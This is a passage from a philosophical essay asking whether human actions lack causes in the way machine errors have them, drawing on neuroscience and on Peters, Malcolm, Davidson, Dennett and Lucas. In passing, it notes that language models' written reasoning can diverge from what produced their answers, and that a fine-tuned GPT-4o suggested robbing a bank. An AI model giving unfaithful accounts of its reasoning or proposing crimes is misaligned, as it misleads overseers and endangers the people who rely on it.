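In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017) collected 17 published cases in which people with no known criminal history began to offend after a brain lesion. The paper mentions Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people after developing a brain tumour. The researchers used *lesion network mapping*, which identifies the regions that normally work together with each damaged area in healthy people. No single region was damaged in every case, but all 17 lesions were connected to the same network, which is involved in moral decisions. The result held in 23 further cases where the timing of the lesion relative to the crimes was less clear.

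The researchers stressed that many people with such lesions never commit a crime, and that genes and social circumstances probably matter too. One of them, the neurologist Michael Fox, said in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that they did not yet know the method's predictive value.

Several experts gave further reasons for caution in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist at Oxford, pointed out that doctors tend to publish a case when a lesion seems to explain a crime, but not when a patient with the same lesion commits no crime. In his team's review of 35 studies with 1,288 participants, the most common finding was no difference in grey matter volume between violent people and others. Graeme Fairchild of the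 University of Bath noted that cause and effect may run the other way, since people who commit crimes also get into more fights and drive drunk more often, and so injure their heads more. A tumour is therefore better evidence than an injury, because fighting does not cause tumours.

More recently, researchers have questioned the mapping method itself. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, show that its basic form comes down to

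LNM = Σ(M × C)

C is a table of how closely the activity in each brain region matches that in every other region, taken from healthy people. M records which regions each patient has damaged. Multiplying them and summing adds together the rows of C for the damaged regions. But activity in some regions matches that in much of the brain, so these regions have high values in most rows. If researchers add enough rows, these regions will have the highest totals wherever the lesions were. In one test, the team took lesions that had disturbed patients' sense of controlling their own movements and shuffled them around the brain 1,000 times. The maps from the shuffled lesions typically had a correlation of 0.75 with the original map.

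Voyles Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Fox and his colleague Shan Siddiqi replied that careful users also test whether a map differs from those for other conditions, and that their own maps pass. Darby's team did make such a comparison, with lesions that cause four other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from one table. František Váša of King's College London thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

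A later study that used the method, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, grouped together 47 patients whose lesions affected a network involving the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Of these patients, 25 had recorded criminal behaviour and 22 did not.

The evidence that brain damage can change a person's conduct doesn't depend on these maps. Masud Husain, a neurologist at Oxford, says most neurologists know patients whose value judgements changed after a brain disease began. But this evidence won't persuade everyone who accepts premise 3. Some may reply that a tumour is the human version of a broken part, and that they meant the premise to be about what healthy people freely do.

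### Moving on a whim

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment on voluntary movement. Healthy volunteers flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. On average it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, whereas the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it.

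Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Libet thought people could still veto the movement in the time that remained. The reported times also depend on people noticing an urge and matching it to a moving spot, which they may not do very accurately.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the signal. They proposed that activity in the brain drifts up and down at random and a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. In each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

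(I − kx) · Δt + noise

I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. If I is 0.11 and k is 0.5, activity without noise would settle at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the person moves only when noise carries the activity over the threshold.

Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. In this model, activity has always just reached the threshold at that moment, so the average rises smoothly towards it. Similarly, if a meteorologist lined up many summers by their first day above 30 degrees, the average temperature would rise over the preceding days, even though the earlier weather was not a preparation for that day.

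Schurger and colleagues tested the model by sometimes playing a click while volunteers were waiting to move, which was their signal to press a button as fast as possible. Under the model, the response should be quick if activity is already near the threshold when the click comes. The recordings before the fastest responses showed a slow drift that began before the click. The volunteers could not have known when the click would come, so the drift was not preparation for responding to it.

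On this account, the start of the readiness potential doesn't mark a hidden decision, and Libet's experiment is weaker evidence against free will. But this doesn't strengthen premise 3, because the movement still comes from the instruction, the push and the drifting activity, while its timing depends on noise. Neither experiment provides much evidence about choices people make for reasons, such as whether to take a job.

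### Noise in neurons

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The voltage depends on *ion channels*, protein pores that let charged atoms through. The heat of surrounding molecules makes these channels open and close at irregular moments. In a large neuron with thousands of channels, the irregularities mostly cancel out, but in a very thin fibre, or when the voltage is just below the threshold, a few channels may determine whether the neuron fires. Signalling between neurons is also irregular, because a neuron passes on a signal by releasing packets of chemicals, and sometimes a signal arrives and no packet is released.

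The 2008 review "Noise in the Nervous System", by Aldo Faisal, Luc Selen and Daniel Wolpert, distinguishes noise from other reasons why a person may respond differently to the same stimulus. The brain is never in quite the same state twice, so responses would vary even without noise. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected current into single neurons from a rat's cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the firing drifted from one trial to the next. When the current fluctuated in the same way each time, the neurons repeated their firing to within about a millisecond. So some of what looks like noise in a living brain is probably the effect of inputs that nobody measured.

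The remaining noise also has causes. A channel opens when molecules knock against it in the right way, and in classical physics the motions of those molecules would be a sufficient cause, as with the noise in a metastable circuit. If quantum mechanics makes some of this motion undetermined, then some firings lack a sufficient cause, but the same would be true of errors in the memory chip with uranium in its lid.

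Turing also accepted that the nervous system isn't a machine that jumps from one definite state to the next, because a small error in the information about the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the impulse that follows. He didn't think this prevented a digital computer from imitating it. Some continuous calculating machines of his day gave slightly different values for pi each time. A digital computer couldn't predict these values exactly, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

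### How well researchers can predict people

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict the course of a life. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had suffered an eviction. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had held back, using

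R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with only four variables did almost as well as the most complicated ones.

This could mean that lives lack sufficient causes, or that the survey missed the ones that mattered. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They found important factors that the survey had not measured, and events that happened after the last measurement. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets. For example, a death in the family when a child is 12 can explain her grades at 15, but it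 could not appear in data collected when she was nine.

Choices in psychology experiments are easier to predict. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion weights on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. On average it gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models.

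Critics doubt that Centaur chooses as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually recall about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the original task's correct answers. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the test materials.

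Centaur's predictions could still be excellent, just as Turing's digital computer could give the right sort of answers for pi. But predicting choices isn't the same as finding their causes. The caretaker could predict that button 4 would give cola on Mondays without knowing why. At best, Centaur's success shows that people's choices follow patterns that can be detected from their earlier choices and the task. Likewise, the poor scores in the Fragile Families Challenge don't show that the outcomes had no causes.

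### What people say about their own reasons

One could ask people why they did something. If a man says he ordered coffee for no reason, that might seem like good evidence for premise 3, since he ought to know.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gave reasons to doubt that people can always identify the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason, as an onlooker would.

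In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected only about a quarter of these swaps, even counting suspicions they reported only afterwards. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

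Researchers have challenged both findings. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers might have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed at least as good as the one they had preferred so far. Position would then have affected the order of inspection, and the shoppers would have been right to say they chose on quality. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but first helped some people to recall in detail how they had made their choice. These people detected 80 per cent of the swaps, while the rest detected 33 per cent. People may therefore know more about their choices than they say in reply to a quick question.

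Even so, these experiments show that saying "for no reason" is weak evidence that an act had no cause, because something like an object's position can influence people who sincerely deny it. A stated reason doesn't prove what caused an act either, and researchers have found similar gaps between language models' written reasoning and what produced their answers. Turing made a related point about originality when he asked who could be certain that their original work hadn't grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

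### Sapolsky and Mitchell

Two books published in 2023 drew opposite conclusions from much of this evidence. In *Determined*, Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, argues that behaviour results from earlier causes that nobody chose. He traces an act back from the neurons that fired a second before to the hormones of that morning, and then to the person's adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose activity was unaffected by any of these.

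One of his weaker examples is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, in which judges granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a break and almost none just before the next. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, so hunger may not have been the reason.

Sapolsky's evidence also falls short of his conclusion. A stressful childhood or a bad night's sleep makes certain behaviour more likely, so it is a contributing cause. Listing many such causes doesn't prove that together they allow only one outcome. For that, he relies on the general principle that everything in the brain has earlier physical causes, and on the claim that quantum events are too small to affect behaviour. Engineers use much the same reasoning when they say that an unexplained fault in an aircraft must have had a cause.

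Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Free Agents* that the physical past does not determine everything a person does. He thinks physics leaves the future partly open and that, because of noise in the brain, the exact state of its molecules doesn't determine what happens next. What the organism as a whole wants and remembers can then help determine the outcome. In his view, animals can also use this noise, for example to move in ways a predator can't predict.

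Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree about whether small undetermined events affect behaviour, and no experiment has settled that. They also disagree about what such an effect would show. If the whole state of the organism, including its aims, still leaves two outcomes open, a critic can say that which one happens is luck. Mitchell would answer that the organism's aims shaped which outcomes were open.

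In Mitchell's account, the organism causes its own behaviour, so human behaviour still has a cause. Even the view more favourable to premise 3 therefore implies only that human behaviour lacks a *sufficient earlier* cause. Anyone defending the everyday argument would have to show that no machine could behave without such a cause, but the memory chip already seems to.

### No copies, no resets and no log

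Investigators can run tests on a machine that they can't run on a person. To use Zeller's method on the man who asked for coffee instead of tea, an investigator would have to return him to his state just before he ordered, take away the smell of coffee, and see whether he asked for tea. Then she would have to return him to that state again and change something else, but he would remember the first test. She can't copy him either, and even an identical twin has had different experiences since before birth.

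The closest a person comes to being reset is probably transient global amnesia, a rare condition in which they cannot form new memories for several hours. Patients often ask the same question every few minutes, sometimes in the same words. We would expect this if the same state and surroundings led to the same behaviour, but nobody controls either precisely enough for it to count as a replay.

Psychologists compare groups instead. If 40 per cent of shoppers choose the stockings on the right and 12 per cent choose those on the left, position probably matters, but this doesn't show that it decided any particular shopper's choice. Burns and Swerdlow could say much more about their patient because his tumour came back, something no doctor would deliberately cause.

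The brain also keeps no log of what its neurons did. Memories are not such a record, and people may alter them each time they recall them. Scanners average brain activity over huge numbers of neurons and several seconds. Even a full wiring diagram wouldn't be enough. Biologists published one in 1986 for a worm with 302 neurons, and they still can't predict its every movement. Engineers can at least record every calculation in a language model.

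But these advantages come from how people build computers. A computer has a log because somebody programmed it to keep one, and it can return to an earlier state because somebody saved that state. If engineers built a machine whose memory nobody could read, copy or restore, they might never learn why a particular failure happened, but they would not conclude that it had no cause.

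## Reasons and causes in the explanation of action

Someone who accepts that all human behaviour has causes can still keep most of the everyday argument by saying that causes are the wrong way to explain what people do. When the man who always orders tea asks for coffee, a good explanation gives his reason, which is that he slept badly and wants to stay awake in a meeting. When the vending machine drops a cola, the explanation is a flipped bit or a mistyped 6, and the machine has no reason. On this version of the argument, humans and machines differ in kind because reasons explain human actions, while only causes explain what machines do.

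A reason shows what the person who acted saw as good about the action. Wanting to stay awake makes it sensible to order coffee, whereas the bit flip explains why the machine gave cola without making that sensible.

### Peters on lapses and breakdowns

The British philosopher R. S. Peters defended a view of this kind in *The Concept of Motivation* (1958). According to Hamlyn's *Motivation*, philosophers of the time were very interested in motives, largely because they wanted to clarify the distinction between reasons and causes. Peters held that we normally understand people through a "rule-following purposive model", in which a person pursues a goal in a way that fits the rules and conventions they live by.

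Peters argued that causes could never fully explain an action, because the same action can consist of very different movements. People can sign a contract quickly or slowly, with either hand, in ink or on a screen. These movements all count as signing only because of a convention, so someone could use a law to predict the movements without knowing that anyone had signed anything.

He thought causal explanation applied mainly to cases where something happens to a person, such as lapses and breakdowns. Asking "What made him do that?" usually suggests that he had no good reason. The schoolteacher whose behaviour changed with his tumour fits this pattern well.

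Peters was right about how people talk, but his point about movements applies to machines too. A chess computer can castle by printing a line of text, lighting up squares on a screen or moving a wooden king with a motorised arm. These all count as castling only because of the rules of chess. Even calling something a malfunction means judging it against a standard that no description of the movements contains. If conventions put signing a contract beyond causal explanation, they also put a computer's castling beyond it.

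### Malcolm's argument against mechanism

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm went further than Peters, who gave reasons and causes different roles. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Malcolm argued that a complete causal explanation of a person's movements would rule out explaining them by reasons. He used "mechanism" to mean the view that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every human movement not caused by an outside force. The theory would treat the body as a complete causal system, like a petrol engine, without referring to desires or intentions.

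In Malcolm's example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If mechanism is true, the states of the man's nervous system are sufficient to produce his movements up the ladder.
2. If those states are sufficient, he would have moved in the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. If he would have moved in the same way anyway, wanting his hat did not cause his movements.
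4. The same goes for every other movement, so if mechanism is true, desires and intentions never affect what anyone does.
5. Desires and intentions that never affected behaviour would not be desires and intentions, so if mechanism is true, nobody has any.
6. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism is true, nobody can assert that it is.

Premise 5 rests on what the word "want" means. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing prevents him, such as a missing ladder or a fear of heights, he will climb. If nothing prevents him and he still doesn't climb, he didn't really want the hat. Malcolm concluded that this principle is not a law of nature, so brain research could never disprove it and could only show that it applies to nobody.

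Malcolm did not think mechanism contradicts itself. He compared asserting it with saying "I am unconscious", which nobody can truly say of themselves. Others can truly say that a person is unconscious, but nobody could assert mechanism if it were true. He added that a believer in mechanism could not hold that belief for a reason. But he accepted that this did not prove mechanism false, and that science ought in principle to be able to confirm it.

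The weakest step is premise 2. Malcolm supported his case with the example of a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. The man didn't open the door, because the motor would have opened it whatever he did. But the motor is separate from the man's hand, and it's much less clear that the brain state of the man who wants the hat is separate from his desire for it. If wanting the hat consists in being in some such state, then without the desire his brain state would have been different, and he might have stayed on the ground.

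Malcolm rejected this reply. He thought it meaningless to look for an intention at some place in the brain, and could not see how having an intention and being in a neural state could turn out to be the same property. Yet he admitted in a postscript that he was "not entirely convinced" that the two explanations exclude each other, and that he had not proved that they do.

The assumption here is that "the mechanistic displaces the purposive", a phrase *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes from another American philosopher, Daniel Dennett. It also raises a problem when applied to machines. The voltages in a chess computer are sufficient for its next move, but it doesn't follow that the computer would have made the same move with a different program, because a different program would have meant different voltages.

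The course notes *Malcolm's Argument* apply the reasoning to machines, concluding that no machine acts autonomously because we can always give its behaviour the equivalent of a neural explanation. But this inference also depends on premise 2. It would separate machines from people only if people's behaviour could not be explained this way, and Malcolm left open whether it could.

### Davidson on acting for one reason rather than another

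Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in Davidson, 2001) that a person's reason for an action is one of its causes. In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do something that will keep one awake, and a belief that the action is of that kind.

Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In one of his examples, you are poisoning a man called Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Davidson pointed out that you could be wrong about which motive made you do it, so there must be a fact about which one it was. Both motives make the poisoning intelligible and fit the pattern of goals and means that Peters described, so neither feature can settle the question. Davidson's answer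 is that you acted on the motive that caused you to act. If he is right, anyone who explains an action by giving the person's reason is already making a claim about its cause.

Davidson accused Peters and other philosophers of using a mistaken argument against the view that reasons are causes. They said a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason and an action are connected by meaning, as wanting to turn on the light is connected with turning it on. Davidson replied that such connections depend on how we describe the cause and the effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause.

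Another objection was that causes require laws, and there are no reliable laws about what people do for reasons. Davidson answered that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if they know no law about which blows break which windows.

Malcolm's contemporary A. I. Melden worried that if actions had causes, the agent would be a "helpless victim" of what happens in him. Davidson thought this worry assumed that someone must be behind every cause. When a man's desire for coffee causes him to walk to the counter, for example, no other person is pushing him.

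According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's article was mainly responsible for overturning a consensus that reasons could not be causes. His argument is partly a challenge to explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to stay awake" in some other way, so a better explanation would undermine it.

Davidson later saw that a reason can cause what someone does without making it intentional. In a 1973 essay he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man to fall, but the climber didn't drop him on purpose. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

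### Reasons without strict laws

The 1963 article left a puzzle, since Davidson also believed that wherever there is a cause there is a strict law. In "Mental Events" (1970), which is in the same collection, he defended three principles that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
- Events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws.
- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

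Davidson reconciled them by arguing that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody should look for a law connecting page 5 with page 13. In the same way, a sudden desire for coffee may cause a man to order it without any strict law about desires and orders. Davidson held that the desire is also a physical event, and that a strict law covers it when we describe it in physical terms. He called this view *anomalous monism*. It is monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because no strict law covers mental events as mental.

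Davidson denied that there could be such laws because we can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time. If a man answers "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, his answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English, means to answer the question, isn't joking, and so on. Each condition we add brings in another mental term. To make sense of him, we also have to treat him as largely consistent and adjust our view of his other beliefs to fit, a requirement that physics doesn't have. Davidson did not claim this was a proof.

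It gives the everyday argument some support, because it means that physics could never replace explanations of actions by reasons. But the lack of a strict law doesn't by itself make people special. There are no strict laws about hurricanes or vending machines either, and Davidson thought that most practical knowledge, and most science, also lacked strict laws.

Marras (1999) describes the 1970 paper as far more controversial than the earlier one. Many critics objected that it leaves reasons with no causal role. If the strict law involves only physical properties, then the electrical and chemical character of the event in the man's brain moved his lips, and it seems irrelevant that the event was a desire for *coffee*. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they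 meant.

Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which of their properties caused the effect. He also held that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If the man had not wanted coffee, his brain would have been in a different state, and he might well have asked for tea. This helps but may not be enough, because one thing can depend on another in this way without being caused by it. If a car's shadow had been somewhere else at noon, the car would have been somewhere else too, but the shadow doesn't move the car.

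Kim raised much the same problem in his objection to downward causation, and it too applies to a machine's program as much as to a person's reasons.

### Three ways of explaining one chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to show that even a machine's behavior can be explained in more than one way. It distinguishes three *stances* that someone can take when predicting or explaining what the computer does.

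From the *physical stance*, we predict a chess computer's moves from the actual condition of its parts and the laws of nature. In principle this could predict every move, but nobody could do the calculations. From the *design stance*, we assume that each part works as designed and work out what the program will do. From the *intentional stance*, we also assume that the design is good, and ask which move would be most rational given the computer's goals and its information about the position. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

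Suppose a chess computer gives up a rook. Its opponent explains that the computer wants to draw the king into a corner, where it can force checkmate. Later the computer promotes a pawn to a queen when a rook would have won. The queen leaves the opponent with no legal move, so the game ends in a draw. This time the explanation is in the design, because the programmer allowed promotion only to a queen. In the next game the screen goes dark, and a technician finds a burnt-out component, which explains the failure without reference to anything the computer was trying to achieve.

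Dennett observed that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they say a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. He thought a person could switch freely among the stances, taking the intentional stance when competing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

People change their explanations of one another in much the same way:

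| Kind of explanation | Chess computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and information | Gives up a rook to force checkmate | Orders coffee to stay awake |
| Design or habit | Makes a queen when only a rook would win | Types "x" for "e" because most patients need X-rays |
| Physical condition | Goes dark because a part has burnt out | Cannot name the drink because a stroke has damaged the brain |

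Dennett pointed out that when people do something unexpected, we first suppose that they didn't hear or didn't know something, and only later doubt that they are being rational. In extreme cases, we stop looking for reasons and look for a pattern in their responses, as we would to work out a machine's design.

We therefore give a different kind of explanation when people or machines break down. Peters noticed this about people, but it is just as true of the chess computer. People who make the everyday argument miss this similarity because they compare machines that fail with people who choose. We explain both the burnt-out part and the stroke physically, and we mention aims when explaining both the rook and the coffee. Physical causes are at work in all four cases, though people seldom mention them when things go well. So the contrast between reasons and causes doesn't by itself separate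 humans from machines.

One could object that this makes it too easy to have reasons. Dennett defined an *intentional system* as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he said that whether a chess computer "really" has them makes no difference to the predictions. He allowed that a sceptic could "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates". By Dennett's definition, even a thermostat closes its switch because it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer.

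The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An explanation by aims is justified only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation unites. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different signals, but in every case it wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing.

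The chess computer does much better than the thermostat. It may save its queen by moving her, blocking an attack or threatening something more valuable, in positions that have little in common physically. These moves all depend on one number in the program, the value of a queen, but that number explains them only as part of a search for good moves, so the explanation still refers to what the program is for.

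### Borrowed aims

An opponent can accept all of this and still say that the computer's reasons are not its own. It tries to checkmate because its programmers wanted a machine that wins, just as Samuel held that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. The American philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who use it.

An example from a 1987 essay by Dennett strongly supports this objection. He imagined a vending machine that accepts American quarters and also accepts, by mistake, a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. If its owner then ships it to Panama to collect those coins, accepting them becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what it is supposed to do must come from its owners.

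Dennett didn't think this made machines different in kind. In 1971 he had set aside the question of where the chess computer came from, because an opponent who ignores its aim of checkmate will lose no matter who gave it that aim. An aim that came from someone else can still explain behaviour. A lawyer's questions in court make sense only if we know that she is trying to get her client acquitted, an aim she took from the client.

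Human aims have a source too. Dennett wanted to explain people's intelligence by their design, and their design by natural selection. In the later essay he described someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot must find energy and deal with rivals that its builder can't foresee, so it will have to set many of its own goals. Its aims would still derive from the builder's. Dennett argued that people are in the same position, as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes.

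This comparison has a flaw, since natural selection has no aims to pass on. People's aims might then be the first real ones, and the robot's only copies. But if aims can arise from a process that had none, a thing's aims don't always belong to whatever produced it. Training complicates the matter further, because nobody had asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to suggest robbing a bank. If there was an aim behind the suggestion, perhaps it came from the people who wrote the crime stories in the training data, but people also get ambitions from books.

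The lawyer still differs from the chess computer in that she took on her client's aim for reasons of her own, such as her fee or her belief in fair trials, and can drop the case if those reasons change. The chess computer can't decide to lose a game to cheer up a child unless somebody has also given it that aim. This is a better candidate for a difference in kind than the contrast between reasons and causes. But tracing a machine's faults can't settle whether it can take up or abandon an aim.

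## What makes something an agent rather than a machine

Even if machine errors and human behaviour had causes of different kinds, it wouldn't follow that only humans are agents. Premise 4 is meant to fill this gap by requiring that an agent sometimes act without the kind of cause that machine errors have. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas defended a similar view, partly by comparing human inconsistencies with the breakdowns of machines.

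### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that no machine can do everything a mind can. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of starting assumptions with rules for deriving statements from them, and it is *consistent* if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. For any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, so the system can't prove it and the formula is true. Lucas held that any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, because it has only a fixed number of types of operation. Such a machine can never produce its own Gödel formula, but a person can see that the formula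 is true. Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine, or any other machine someone might propose.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main objection, as Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument*. A person must know that the system is consistent to see that the formula is true. Without that knowledge, they can conclude only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can usually prove that too. The machine can't prove its own consistency, but perhaps people can't establish theirs either. People contradict themselves, so they might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

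Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He compared them to a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that worked on inconsistent principles would assert that 2 and 2 make 5. People don't do this, and when they notice a contradiction they give up one of the beliefs that led to it.

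This is a fair description of how people behave, but it doesn't establish that their principles are consistent. They might contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Lucas himself gave the example of early set theory, which mathematicians trusted until they found a contradiction in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several other objections. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a formal system matching a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write its Gödel formula. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert, though this limit doesn't make him a different kind of thing from his readers.

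Lucas's reply also means that malfunctions can't be used to tell people from machines. He thought both malfunction, so he set malfunctions aside and compared how people and machines work when nothing goes wrong. The difference he claimed to find would exist even if no machine ever broke down, whereas the everyday argument relies on breakdowns to show what machines are really like.

### When a machine stops counting as a machine

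Turing suggested that minds might be like atomic piles, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal above it. Lucas accepted that machines might be similar, and that above a certain complexity a machine might stop being predictable even in principle and start doing intelligent things no programmer had planned. He held that such a thing would "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act", and that its builders would have created a mind. People could then bring new minds into the world either by having children or by connecting enormous numbers of valves and relays. Decades later, Lucas repeated that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own.

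On this usage, the claim that no machine has a mind is true by definition, like the claim that no bachelor is married, so nobody could refute it by building something that has a mind. It therefore doesn't settle whether the computer on someone's desk, or a successor to it, could come to have a mind, a question Lucas answered with "perhaps".

Lucas defined "machine" independently of minds. Under his definition, we must be able to understand how the whole works from how its parts work, and each part must either do what its construction and initial state determine or choose at random from a fixed list of operations. This definition doesn't by itself exclude people, so Lucas needed Gödel's theorem to argue that they aren't machines.

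Lucas's definition allows for random choices, which counts against premise 4. He described a machine that chooses its next step by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in a container in the last half-minute. According to standard physics, its choices have no sufficient cause, but Lucas still called it "entirely mechanistic".

Language models make Lucas's view harder to apply. They do things that most people would recognise as intelligent and that no programmer wrote into them. Yet each of their operations is either a fixed calculation or a random choice from a list of tokens, so they still fit his definition of a machine. If he answered that a model is predictable in principle when someone has saved its seed, he would imply that the radium machine, whose choices nobody could predict even in principle, is closer to having a mind than the language model, which surely he didn't want.

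### Chance and luck

Suppose a casino releases the ball on its roulette wheel whenever a certain atom decays. Nothing in the earlier state of the world determines where the ball will land, but nobody thinks the wheel chooses the number. Although Aaronson takes unpredictability more seriously than most writers on free will, he agrees in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the randomness of a radioactive atom has nothing to do with freedom. Being unpredictable doesn't make a deterministic machine an agent either, as the box that flashes the opposite colour from every prediction shows.

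A defender of premise 4 can say that acting without a sufficient cause is only one requirement for agency, and that the wheel fails the others because it has no beliefs or aims. But it's hard to see what acting without a sufficient cause adds once the others are met. Philosophers call this difficulty the *luck objection*.

In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher who believes in free will, used a thought experiment to illustrate how an undetermined choice can seem random. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing before her decision settles what she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to the moment before she decided and lets it run again, a thousand times. Suppose she tells the truth in about half of the replays and lies in the rest. Her character, reasons and efforts up to that moment are the same every time, so they can't explain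 why she lied in one replay and not in another. Anyone watching the replays would find it hard to avoid concluding that whether she lies is a matter of chance.

Robert Kane, who thinks free will requires some undetermined choices, answered that chance need not remove control. He imagined a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. In Kane's view she is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. This explains why either choice would be hers, but not why she made one rather than the other, which was the objection.

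Other philosophers hold that the person causes the choice, rather than any event in the person. On this account, human choices do have causes, though of an unusual kind. Critics ask why the same person would choose to tell the truth in one replay and to lie in the next.

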